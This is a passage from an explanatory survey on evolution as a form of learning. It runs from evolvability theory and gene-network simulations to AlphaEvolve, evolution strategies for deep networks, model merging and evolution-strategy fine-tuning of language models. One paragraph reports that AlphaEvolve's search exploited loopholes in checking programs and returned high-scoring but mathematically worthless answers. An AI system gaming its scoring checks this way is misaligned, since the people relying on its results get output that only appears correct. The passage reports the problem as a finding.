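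Parity functions have no such route. They require a response when an odd number of signals from a particular group are present. An organism that uses the wrong group, even one with only one signal too many, is right exactly half the time, so its performance doesn't indicate which group to try next. With 50 signals there are about $10^{15}$ groups. Valiant showed that no mutation scheme can evolve parity functions in feasible time. They are an extreme case of Minsky's flat ground, where small changes don't change the score.

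His proof used a known limit on learners that get only averages over many examples and never see individual ones. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that a class is evolvable if and only if a learner could master it using only estimates of how well each candidate function's answers correlate with the right ones, which is the information a fitness score provides. Evolution in Valiant's model is therefore a restricted form of learning, since other learners can also get information about the situations themselves or use individual examples.

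Feldman's proof does not show that real organisms learn this well. It turns a learning algorithm into a mutation scheme by building the algorithm's steps into the genome and into the mutants each genome can produce. Nobody has found a genome organised like that. In 2011 he proved that the functions in the example of signals 1 and 3 are not evolvable, in Valiant's original sense, if a single mutation scheme has to work however common each combination of signals is. The model also assumes one fixed ideal and leaves out the competition that makes fitness shift in nature.

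### Genes as players in a game

Valiant's organisms do not mate, but in 2014 Erick Chastain, Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and Umesh Vazirani argued that sexual populations carry out a well-known learning procedure called multiplicative weights. For example, someone using this procedure to consult several forecasters gives each one a weight, and after every forecast she multiplies that weight by a factor that is larger for better forecasts. In the long run she does nearly as well, on average, as if she had followed the best single forecaster from the start.

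In their result, each gene is a player, its versions are the forecasters, and the organism's fitness is the payoff that all the genes share. In the earlier example, the matched combinations AB and ab have fitness 1.1 and the mismatched ones have 1.0. If 60 per cent of the population carries B, A has an average fitness of 1.06 and a has 1.04, so selection multiplies A's share by slightly more than a's. The proof assumes that selection is weak and that mating shuffles genes so thoroughly that organisms with A are no more or less likely than others to carry B.

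Reshef Meir and David Parkes showed in 2015 that the match holds without either assumption. The result is therefore more general but less informative, because it does not depend on anything special about sex. They concluded, against Chastain and his co-authors, that the match guarantees nothing about the population beyond what biologists could already deduce from the fact that it settles down. The procedure's own guarantee is also weak here, because it compares each version of a gene with the alternatives given what the other genes did. A population can satisfy that guarantee while stuck on one of Wright's minor peaks.

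### Selection on the links between genes

All these results concern which of the available variants become common. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) were more interested in how past selection changes which variants appear next. They drew on work on gene regulation. Genes make products that switch other genes on or off, so a mutation in one gene can alter several traits at once, depending on how the genes are linked. These links are heritable, and selection can change them.

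Let $b_{ij}$ be the effect of gene $j$ on trait $i$, let $p_j$ be the gene's activity (positive if above its normal level, negative if below), and let $s_i$ be 1 or −1 according to whether the surroundings favour a high or low value of the trait. If gene $j$ is active, a mutation that increases $b_{ij}$ raises trait $i$, which helps when $s_i$ is 1. If the gene is below its normal level, the same mutation lowers the trait and helps when $s_i$ is −1. The helpful direction for the link is therefore the sign of $s_i\,p_j$. In a well-adapted organism $p_j$ is close to its own favoured value $s_j$, so selection pushes the link in the direction of

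$$s_i\, s_j$$

This closely resembles a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, by which the connection between two nerve cells strengthens when they are active together. A Hebbian network computes the change in the connection's strength from the cells' activity, whereas selection produces it by keeping only the random mutations that help.

Suppose a species has spent long periods in open country, where long front and hind legs are best, and long periods in woodland, where both should be short. Selection favours a positive link between front and hind leg length in both habitats because, if long is $1$ and short is $-1$, the products $1 \times 1$ and $-1 \times -1$ are both positive. Later, a single mutation that lengthens the front legs will also lengthen the hind legs, and the species can evolve from one form to the other in fewer steps. Past selection has changed which variants appear,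 although mutations are as random as before.

The longstanding objection is that selection can't build something for a future benefit. Kounios, a member of Watson's research group, calls this an "indisputable fact" in his thesis. The group replies that the link doesn't need a future benefit, because it already helps the present animal develop matching legs. Its effect on later evolution is a by-product. By Williams's rule for functions, we could then say that the link evolved to coordinate the legs, but not that it evolved to speed up future adaptation.

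Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, extended the argument to ecosystems and to new kinds of individual. If two species often flourish at the same time, each benefits from traits that reduce competition between them, which makes them more likely to flourish together again. This is like unsupervised learning, in which a network reinforces frequent combinations whether or not they are good. The ecosystem may come to "remember" combinations of species, but nothing makes those combinations useful to it. If two organisms often reproduce together, selection may tie their reproduction together more closely, as happened with the bacteria that became parts of our cells. The group compared this with deep learning, where one layer of a network builds units that the next layer can use. The argument for genes is by far the best developed of the three, because it is supported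 by a derivation and several simulations.

Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016), in *Evolution and Learning*, responded to Watson and Szathmáry with "used together, fused together", a version of Hebb's slogan. Livnat proposes that mutation is more likely to join genes that are active in the same cells at the same time. If so, mutation would be partly Hebbian even without selection shaping the links.

### Remembering old forms and producing new ones

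*The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"* (2014), by Watson, Wagner and colleagues, describes simulated gene networks that evolved while the target of selection kept changing. Afterwards, the networks could recall several earlier targets by recreating them, sometimes from random starting states and without further selection.

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) tested whether such networks could also produce useful forms that had never been selected. Their simulated organisms resembled insects with four parts, such as antennae and forewings, each controlled by four traits. Selection fully favoured only two of the 16 possible settings for a part, one that made the part present and one that made it absent. They defined a family of eight target forms from different combinations of parts, and selected for only three of them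 in turn. They then started development from 5,000 random states and counted the forms that appeared.

The result depended on how fast the target changed. When it changed every two generations, the network settled on a single compromise form that was never a target. When it changed every 4 million generations, the network settled on the first target and couldn't learn the others. When it changed every 40,000 generations, the network remembered all three targets and also produced three new members of the family, though it produced the new ones less often. No rate of change produced all eight members of the family.

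The network over-fitted, meaning that it memorised its examples at the expense of the general pattern. When the target changed every 20,000 generations, the network's fit to the whole family improved at first and then got worse, while its fit to the three past targets kept improving. Having only three targets encourages over-fitting. Traits within a part always go together in the same way, so the average of $s_i s_j$ across targets is always 1 or −1. For traits in two independent parts, the average should be zero, but three values of 1 or −1 can't add up to zero. Their average must be at least a third in size, which creates a link that reflects only a coincidence.

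Machine-learning researchers reduce over-fitting by adding noise or by penalising complexity, and Kouvaris and colleagues tried the evolutionary equivalents. Noise in the target slowed the over-fitting, and a fitness cost on strong links stopped it getting worse. A cost proportional to the total size of the links, which tends to eliminate weak ones, worked best. With this cost, the network produced all eight forms, including one it never produced with noise or the other cost. A cost is biologically plausible, since cells use energy to make the molecules that regulate genes. But when the researchers raised the strength of the cost from 0.22 to 0.4, the network learned nothing.

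In a final test, they froze the links and gave each network 2,500 generations to reach each of the eight targets. Networks that had evolved with noise or a cost reached the targets faster. But learning from three examples had taken 9 million generations, which is very slow when measured by the amount of experience required.

One weakness of these simulations is that they used a single genotype to represent the average organism, rather than a real population. The program accepted every mutation that improved fitness, however slightly. Mutations altered each link by less than 0.0001, and in nature chance would overwhelm most advantages from changes that small.

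*Phenotypes to remember* (Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues, 2020) repeated the memory experiment with 100 individuals, each with 100 genes. The population had to develop three different embryos into three different adults as the surroundings changed at random. It succeeded, and the average network over 300 runs had positive and negative links mostly where a modified Hebbian rule predicted them. The rule was modified because the model's genes were either on or off, and a gene that is off has no influence, so selection can't shape its links. With every 100 additional genes, the population could remember about two to six more forms. In each generation, the program still replaced a random individual with a copy of the fittest, because a more realistic scheme would have caused too much drift in such a small population.

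Other simulations support the central mechanism. In *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* (2023), mutations came to affect two traits together when the traits' best values changed together, but not when they changed independently. Evidence from living things is suggestive but not conclusive. Szilágyi and colleagues mention mutant chickens that grow teeth like a crocodile's, which indicates that birds still carry some of the developmental machinery of toothed ancestors. They also suggest that developmental memory could help explain how about 700 species of cichlid fish appeared in Lake Victoria within 15,000 years, but they did not test this against the fishes' genes.

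### Whether this counts as foresight

A network that produces five forms it was never selected for does more than reproduce forms selected in the past. Kouvaris and colleagues say that this makes it less mysterious how selection, which acts only on present fitness, can seem to anticipate future conditions. Learning systems have no information from the future either, but they predict well when the future shares a pattern with the past.

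The learned bias becomes a handicap when a new environment lacks the regularities of past ones. If an animal from the earlier example moves to a place where long front legs and short hind legs are best, a mutation that lengthens its front legs will, because of the positive link, also lengthen its hind legs. In the simulation, some of the over-fitted networks never reached one of the targets. The successful networks did well partly because the researchers had built the family of targets from independent parts, which suits a penalty that removes links. As with the no free lunch theorem, the bias helped because the problem had a regularity that matched it.

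Intelligent beings rely on the past as evolution does, for example when they expect the sun to rise, but they can also act on particular information about what is coming. A farmer who hears that a dam upstream will close next year can plant something else before the river falls. The gene network cannot use such information, and it goes on favouring the same variants until selection changes it. It also never compares the results of two possible changes. Watson himself writes in a popular essay, *Intelligent design without a creator?*, that the intelligent part is not explicit "thinking ahead".

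The simulations weaken the claim that evolution is completely blind. They show that selection can bias later variation towards forms that are likely to be useful, judging by past environments. This is some evidence that evolution counts as intelligent under definitions based on adapting or on generalising from experience. The simulations don't show that evolution plans, and its only goal in them is whatever the programmer puts in the fitness function.

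In 2022 Vitaly Vanchurin, Eugene Koonin and two colleagues went further, proposing a theory of evolution as learning on many levels, from molecules to ecosystems. In their theory, every level reduces a loss function, the measure of error that learning lowers. To explain a real population this way, researchers must specify its loss function and measure the loss independently. Mean fitness can't generally be used to define the loss, because selection can lower mean fitness.

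*Evolution by natural induction* (2025) describes adaptation without natural selection. It considers networks whose connections give way slightly under stress. After each occasional disturbance, the network settles into an arrangement, and the connections under most strain yield a little, which makes that arrangement easier to return to. Over many disturbances, the network can store patterns, generalise from them and solve difficult problems with conflicting constraints. The paper suggests that gene networks, metabolism and ecosystems all meet these conditions and so could learn in this way, but nobody has yet shown how much of any organism's design arose this way. There is also no general reason why an arrangement with less internal stress should help an organism survive. If the idea is right, it supports the view that learning needs no mind, because even a suitable network of springs could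 learn.

### When a language model proposes the variants

In these simulations, any bias in the variation had to evolve, but a programmer can instead supply it by having a language model make the changes. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described FunSearch, in which a model writes new versions of a short computer program, an automatic test scores them, and good versions go back into the model's instructions as examples to improve on. AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in 2025, does this with longer programs and stronger models. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The company reports that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

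This is still an evolutionary algorithm, with inheritance, variation and selection by score, but the variation is no longer blind. The model was trained on vast amounts of human writing and code, is given earlier attempts with their scores, and can change a line because it looks like the cause of a fault. Turing expected his experimenter to supply this kind of help. A random change to a character usually stops a program from running. Friedberg had much the same trouble in the 1950s.

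AlphaEvolve's developers tested how much each part contributed. When they removed the evolutionary loop, so that the model always started from the same initial program, the results were worse on both problems they tried. The results were also worse when a smaller model made all the proposals. Selection therefore adds something the model doesn't achieve alone, because it keeps a lucky improvement and makes it the starting point for the next. But success also depends on the quality of the proposals, so it can't be evidence that random variation and selection are intelligent. Any understanding of programming that went into the result was already in the model, whose weights AlphaEvolve doesn't change during a run.

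Informed proposals can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, reported in 2025 that its similar system ShinkaEvolve had found a record-breaking way to pack 26 circles into a square after about 150 proposals. Evolving the trail-following ants of the early 1990s took about 6 million networks, for a much simpler task. The comparison overstates the newer system's advantage because it leaves out the language model's training data, which would also count under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

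Even with a knowledgeable proposer, the loop still exploits badly written scores. In late 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues described applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. Where the checking program had a loophole, such as a tolerance for small numerical errors, the search was liable to find it and return a high-scoring answer that was mathematically worthless. The researchers had to tighten the checks and run the search again.

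## Evolving the weights of deep networks, 2017–2024

AlphaEvolve doesn't change the weights of its language model, and for a long time evolving that many weights seemed infeasible. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) recalled in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that researchers had generally thought evolution faltered above about 10,000 weights. That belief weakened in March 2017, when a team at the AI company OpenAI evolved networks with more than a million weights. The team's evolution strategy uses the scores of all the offspring to estimate which way to move the parent's weights, rather than selecting the best offspring.

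### Estimating a gradient from scores

The strategy makes many noisy copies of the parent and tries to raise their average score. Let $\theta$ be the parent's weights, $F(\theta)$ its score, $\sigma$ the noise scale, and $\varepsilon$ a list of random numbers, one per weight, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average score of the cloud of copies is then

$$J(\theta) = \mathrm{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

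To raise it, the program needs the gradient of $J$, which is the list of rates at which $J$ changes with each weight. Scores alone are enough to estimate this, for a reason that is easiest to see with a single weight. $J$ averages the scores at all points $z$, and each point counts in proportion to the height there of a bell curve $p$ centred on $\theta$:

$$J(\theta) = \int F(z)\,p(z-\theta)\,dz, \qquad p(u) \propto e^{-u^2/2\sigma^2}$$

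If $\theta$ moves, the bell curve moves with it, but the score at each point stays the same. We therefore only have to differentiate the bell curve, whose formula we know. Its height at $z$ changes at the rate $p(z-\theta)\,(z-\theta)/\sigma^2$. Since $z-\theta$ is $\sigma\varepsilon$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right]$$

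The same argument applies to every weight in a longer list. With $n$ offspring that have noise $\varepsilon_i$ and scores $F_i$, the program estimates the gradient and moves the parent a little way along it, with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_i F_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha g$$

Suppose we want to maximise $F(x) = -(x-3)^2$, starting from $x = 0$, with a noise scale of 0.5 and two offspring whose noise is $+1$ and $-1$. The offspring are at 0.5 and −0.5, and they score −6.25 and −12.25. The estimate is

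$$g = \frac{(-6.25)(+1) + (-12.25)(-1)}{2 \times 0.5} = 6$$

The true gradient is $-2(x-3)$, which is also 6 at $x = 0$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parent moves to 0.6. The match is exact partly because of the noise we chose. With noise of $+e$ and $-e$, the estimate is $6e^2$, which can be far from 6 for a single pair but averages 6 over many pairs.

The method also works where backpropagation fails because the gradient is zero. Suppose the score is 1 if $x$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and the parent is at −0.5. A tiny change in $x$ doesn't change the score, so the gradient there is zero. But with a noise scale of 0.5, about 16 per cent of the offspring land above 0, and this share increases as the parent moves right. The offspring's average score therefore has a nonzero gradient, which the method can follow.

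### Scores from a thousand workers

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) based the method in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* on the natural evolution strategies that Daan Wierstra and others had described in 2008. They tested it on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, as in pole balancing. Policy gradients, one of the usual methods at the time, add randomness to a network's actions and then make the actions in successful attempts more likely. Each action adds a random choice, so the variance of the estimated change to the weights grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions in an attempt. An evolution strategy adds noise to the weights only once per attempt, which avoids this growth in variance. In the video game Pong, their networks learned about equally fast whether they chose an action on every frame or on every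 fourth.

The main advantage was that the work divided easily among computers. A computer's random numbers come from a formula that always gives the same sequence when it starts from the same number, called a seed. Salimans and colleagues gave every computer the seeds of all the others. Each computer scored its own noisy network, sent out the score, and used the seeds to reconstruct the other computers' noise, so they all made the same update. For a network with a million weights, each computer sent a few bytes instead of about four megabytes.

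They also made the estimate less erratic in two ways. First, they used mirrored noise, always trying $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ together. In the worked step, the offspring with noise $+1$ alone would have given an estimate of $-6.25/0.5 = -12.5$, which points away from the best value. Second, they replaced the scores with ranks, so that one extreme result could not dominate an update. If four offspring score 10, 11, 12 and 5,000, the best one counts as 0.5 and the next as about 0.17.

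One test was to make a simulated humanoid robot walk. This took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, roughly as long as standard reinforcement learning, and 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total. Some of the evolved robots walked sideways or backwards, which the researchers never saw with TRPO, a leading policy-gradient method.

The other main test was 51 Atari video games, which the networks played from the pictures on the screen. With 720 processors, training took about an hour per game. The evolution strategy scored better on 23 games and worse on 28 than the published results for A3C, a policy-gradient method, which had trained for a day. The evolution strategy used a billion frames per game, or about 193 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second, while A3C used 320 million, or about 62 days. Salimans and colleagues reported that the evolution strategy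 needed three to ten times as much data to match A3C on most games. The total computation was about the same, because the evolution strategy needs no backward passes and no second network to predict rewards. This makes it suitable when a simulator can produce data easily, but poorly suited to training a physical robot.

Although the split was even, the gap between the two methods varied greatly from game to game. The evolution strategy scored 11,200 in Kangaroo, where A3C scored 106, but only 9.5 in Breakout, where A3C scored 552. The evolution strategy scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things correctly before earning any points. If every offspring scores zero, the estimated gradient is also zero.

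The method was also unreliable until the researchers changed the networks. On some games, adding noise to the weights produced players that repeated one action whatever was on the screen, so their scores were uninformative. They fixed this by rescaling the signals inside the network based on a fixed sample of screens, which made networks early in training more sensitive to small changes in the picture.

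### A genetic algorithm on four million weights

Since this evolution strategy estimates a gradient, its success left open whether a plain genetic algorithm could also train large networks. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a very simple one on networks with over 4 million weights. In each generation, the algorithm scored 1,000 networks on an Atari game and kept the best 20 as parents. It did not use recombination, so each offspring was a copy of one randomly chosen parent with a little noise added to every weight. It also carried the best network over unchanged, after replaying the top ten 30 times each to check that their scores weren't luck.

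They stored each network as a list of random seeds, one for the starting weights and one for each mutation, which is enough to rebuild the network exactly. After 500 generations, the list takes up less than two kilobytes at 28 bits per seed, while the weights take up about 16 megabytes. This works only for networks evolved this way.

On 13 games, the genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy and DQN (another well-known method that uses backpropagation) each had the best score on three, and A3C had the best on four. To find out how much the genetic algorithm's selection had contributed, Such and colleagues also generated random networks, without breeding from any of them, for about the same number of frames. These are the scores on five of the games:

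| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategy | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 649 | 714 |

Random search beat DQN on three of the 13 games, the evolution strategy on three, and A3C on six. In Frostbite, the player has to jump between rows of moving ice to build an igloo and then go inside. One random network built the igloo, entered it immediately, and started again on a harder level. The network had a median score of 3,170 over 200 games with varied starts, so this wasn't just a lucky sequence of moves.

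The genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13 games, clearly on nine of them, so selection helped. But random search's success suggests that some of these games were easier than researchers had assumed, and that the established methods did badly on them because of their own weaknesses. In Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score in its first generation, before any selection. In Assault, it barely improved on random networks and stayed far behind A3C. The comparison with DQN and A3C is rough, because DQN had trained on a fifth as many frames and A3C's scores came from games that began at positions reached by human players.

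On the walking robot, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy and did slightly worse. The network had only about 167,000 weights, so its size alone doesn't explain the difference, and Such and colleagues could not explain it.

They also built a maze that rewarded straight-line closeness to the goal, but where heading directly for the goal led into a dead end. The genetic algorithm and DQN both got stuck there. The genetic algorithm reached the goal when the researchers ignored the reward and selected networks that finished in places where few others had. This method, novelty search, was already known from work on small networks.

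### How closely the estimate follows the gradient

In games, an evolution strategy's gradient estimates cannot be checked because nobody can compute the true gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore used handwritten digit recognition, where backpropagation provides it. They trained a network of 3,274,634 weights with each method, using the same batches of 50 images. With 10,000 offspring per update, the evolution strategy's estimate had an average correlation of only 3.9 per cent with the true gradient, whereas backpropagation's gradients for two different batches had a correlation of 39 per cent. Yet after 2,000 updates the network trained by the evolution strategy classified 96.99 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 98.69 per cent for backpropagation.

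Even a very rough estimate of the gradient is enough to learn from, as long as its errors are random and cancel out over many updates. But learning this way takes a lot of computation. The evolution strategy ran a network on a billion images in total, while backpropagation needed 100,000 forward passes and 100,000 backward passes.

Testing larger populations directly would have taken too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues simulated them by adding random noise to the true gradient until its correlation with the original fell to a chosen level. With the noise set to match 10,000 offspring, the learning curve was almost identical to the one produced by 10,000 real offspring. At a correlation of 20 per cent, the simulation reached 98.99 per cent accuracy after 40,000 updates, close to backpropagation's 99.11 per cent. The researchers found that reaching that correlation takes about 274,000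 offspring. They never trained a network with that many, so parity with backpropagation at that size is a prediction.

These correlations are low because each offspring measures the slope in only one random direction, and in a space of millions of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. With $N$ offspring and $n$ weights, the best correlation we can expect is about $\sqrt{N/n}$ when $N$ is much smaller than $n$. For 10,000 offspring that is 5.5 per cent, a little above the measured 3.9. Because the correlation grows with the square root of $N$, 27 times as many offspring improved it only about fivefold.

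Zhang and colleagues concluded that evolution strategies would probably never be a natural choice where the exact gradient is available. They thought the case for them was stronger in reinforcement learning, because backpropagation also has only a noisy estimate of the gradient there.

### Weights that tolerate disturbance

The evolution strategy maximises the average score of the cloud, which can be quite different from the parent's own score. In a made-up landscape with two peaks, the score is $10 - 1000d^2$ near one and $8 - 10d^2$ near the other, where $d$ is the distance from the top. With a noise scale of 0.1, a cloud centred on the first peak averages $10 - 1000 \times 0.01 = 0$, and one centred on the second averages 7.9. The strategy therefore favours the lower, broader peak, where small changes to the weights reduce the score only slightly.

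Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this on landscapes with two variables in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. One landscape was a ring around a hole, where the score was lowest. A strategy with large noise moved its parent into the hole because most of the offspring then landed on the ring. On a ridge that rose as it narrowed, large noise stopped the parent partway up. But large noise also carried the search across a gap where the score was zero, though only when there was higher ground on the far side.

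Lehman and colleagues then tested networks of about 167,000 weights that could already make the humanoid robot walk, ten each from the evolution strategy, the genetic algorithm and TRPO. They added random noise to each network's weights 1,000 times and divided the median score of the disturbed copies by the original's score. The evolution strategy's networks kept significantly more of their score than the others. This was partly to be expected, because the noise had the same scale as the noise used to train them. But the genetic algorithm's networks still kept less of their score even when the noise was reduced to the scale of their own, much smaller mutations. The genetic algorithm selects networks by their own scores, without considering how their possible mutants would score.

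Favouring weights that tolerate changes can hold back the search. In the maze, the evolution strategy did worse than the genetic algorithm and usually got stuck at a narrow corridor before the dead end. Some of its offspring could probably get through, but if most hit the walls, the average score is higher when the search stays further back. Lehman and colleagues suggested that networks that tolerate changed weights might also tolerate other disturbances, such as unfamiliar opponents, but they had not tested this.

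Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, argued that the distinction between the two methods fades in large networks. They proved that, as the number of weights grows, the evolution strategy's estimate converges in direction with that of a method that measures the slope between the parent and randomly chosen points nearby. This happens because, when there are many weights, random mutations place all the offspring at nearly the same distance from the parent, about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise scale and $n$ is the number of weights. For the walking robot, with a noise scale of 0.02, that distance is about 8.2, give or take 0.014.

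However, the proof compares methods that use the same size of noise, whereas Lehman and colleagues were contrasting large noise with tiny steps. Raisbeck and colleagues themselves say that the shared estimate matches the parent's own gradient only if the noise is small. They may be right to doubt that larger noise made the method successful, but the robot experiment still shows that noise size affects which weights the method finds.

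### Why few people expected it to scale

By 2020 OpenAI had used backpropagation to train GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, while evolution had trained networks with no more than a few million. If the number of offspring has to grow in proportion to the number of weights, reaching even the 3.9 per cent correlation in a model with 7 billion weights would require about 21 million offspring per update, each a separate run of the whole model. Combining the noise also took time. Zhang and colleagues needed about 90 seconds to add up the noise from 10,000 offspring for a single update, although they reduced this to 1.4 seconds by changing only 5,000 weights in each of 50,000 offspring.

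Theory also suggested that evolution would scale poorly to large networks. Salimans and colleagues cited a result that, for general problems without smooth scores, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more discouraging 2019 analysis by Anirudh Vemula and others, in which the amount of exploration needed when changing weights grew with the square of their number. A thousand times as many weights would then require a million times as much exploration. For methods that explore by varying actions, the amount needed depended on the number of possible actions and the length of the task, neither of which is affected by a language model's size.

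Salimans and colleagues had already given a reason for doubting such calculations. If a model predicts a number from one input, we can feed it that input twice, with a separate weight for each copy. The model then has twice as many weights, but only their sum affects the prediction, so the problem is no harder once we reduce the noise accordingly. The difficulty depends on how many directions in the space of weights affect the score, and in a large network this could be far fewer than the number of weights. In the group's own Atari experiments, larger networks did slightly better. The pessimism therefore seems to have been based more on extrapolation than on failed attempts, though some results were disappointing. In 2024, for example, a genetic algorithm that adjusted about 9.5 million weights of a language network did worse than ordinary training.

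### Searching fewer numbers

Most researchers who wanted to apply evolution to language models avoided the problem by evolving fewer weights. Qiu and colleagues mention a team that used CMA-ES in 2022 to evolve only a model's last layer, which had 325 weights. They also mention a 2024 study that evolved an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. A common kind of adapter stores the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, two thin tables with 2,000 numbers each can replace a million numbers. The adapters in the 2024 study had at most 1,600 numbers, few enough for CMA-ES, whose matrix would then have about 1.3 million distinct entries.

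Sakana AI went further and evolved only a recipe for mixing finished models. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, started with three models of 7 billion weights, one good at Japanese and two good at mathematics in English. Other people had made all three by further training the same base model. It is therefore possible to subtract the base weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ from the weights $\theta_k$ of each model and add the differences together:

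$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_k \lambda_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The researchers' version also discards some of each model's changes at random, scales up the rest to compensate, and leaves out changes whose sign conflicts with the prevailing one. Each model needs two numbers, one for how strongly to add its changes and one for the share of them to keep, so CMA-ES had six numbers to set for the three models. It tried 1,000 recipes, and the researchers scored each merged model on 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese.

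On 250 other problems, the best merged model got 52.0 per cent right. The three source models got 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 per cent, because an answer counted only if the number was correct and the working was in Japanese. Merging by the same method with standard settings scored 35.2 per cent, so the evolutionary search added about 17 points. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single source model on the same 1,069 problems reached 43.2 per cent at best. The evolved strengths added up to nearly 2, whereas a person mixing models would probably have chosen strengths that added up to 1.

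Akiba and colleagues also evolved the path that data takes through the layers, which can cross from one model to another. The search decided which of 192 layer slots to include and how to scale the signal between layers. This method alone solved 36.4 per cent of the 250 problems. Applied to the merged model, it solved 55.2 per cent, compared with 52.0 per cent for the merged model without it. That difference is eight problems, which could be chance.

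This result was useful and took very little computation, but it isn't evidence that evolution can set billions of weights, because backpropagation had set them all and evolution only chose how to blend them. Evolution may not be the most efficient method even for blending. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using a statistical model fitted to past scores, finds blends of competitive quality in far fewer trials when it only has to set mixing strengths.

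In September 2025, Qiu and colleagues reported evolving every weight in language models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 offspring per generation. Their result challenged the belief that evolution strategies could not scale.

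## Fine-tuning language models by evolution strategies, 2025–2026

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using backpropagation to set its billions of weights. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on particular skills. For skills where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics, they mostly use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, choosing every token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A program scores the answers, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. The two main methods are PPO, which usually trains a second network to predict scores, and GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for the same problem. Both often penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

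Qiu and colleagues kept the scores and dropped the backpropagation.

### Thirty noisy copies

Each generation of their evolution strategy (ES) goes through these steps:

1. The program picks 30 random seeds. Each seed $i$ fixes a list of random numbers $\varepsilon_i$, one for every weight in the model.
2. For each seed, the program adds the noise $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to the model's weights, one layer at a time. The noise scale $\sigma$ is 0.001.
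3. The noisy model answers the training problems, always choosing its most likely token, and gets a single average score, $R_i$. The program then regenerates the noise from the seed and subtracts it, which restores the parent.
4. The program standardises the 30 scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives $Z_i$.
5. It moves the parent's weights $\theta$ by the score-weighted average of the noise, where $N$ is 30 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.0005:

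$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

This is the gradient estimate that OpenAI's researchers used in 2017, with the division by $\sigma$ absorbed into the learning rate. Qiu and colleagues left out mirrored noise, ranking and other refinements to see how well the basic method worked.

After standardising, only relative scores matter. If four offspring solve 40, 42, 44 and 46 per cent of the problems, their standardised scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These would be the same if every offspring's original score were 30 percentage points lower.

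The method also saves memory. Backpropagation has to store a gradient for every weight, and the usual optimiser keeps two more numbers per weight. The evolution strategy only has to store the model and, temporarily, one layer of noise.

### The Countdown results

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target, such as 3, 5 and 9 into 24. In September 2025, Qiu and colleagues reported that their evolution strategy raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent. The best reinforcement-learning run reached 32.5 per cent. They used the same evolution-strategy settings for every model but tuned the settings for each reinforcement-learning run, which should have favoured reinforcement learning.

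A revised version in 2026 added other implementations of reinforcement learning, and some of them did much better. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best RL run, 2025 version | Best RL run, revised version | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
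| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

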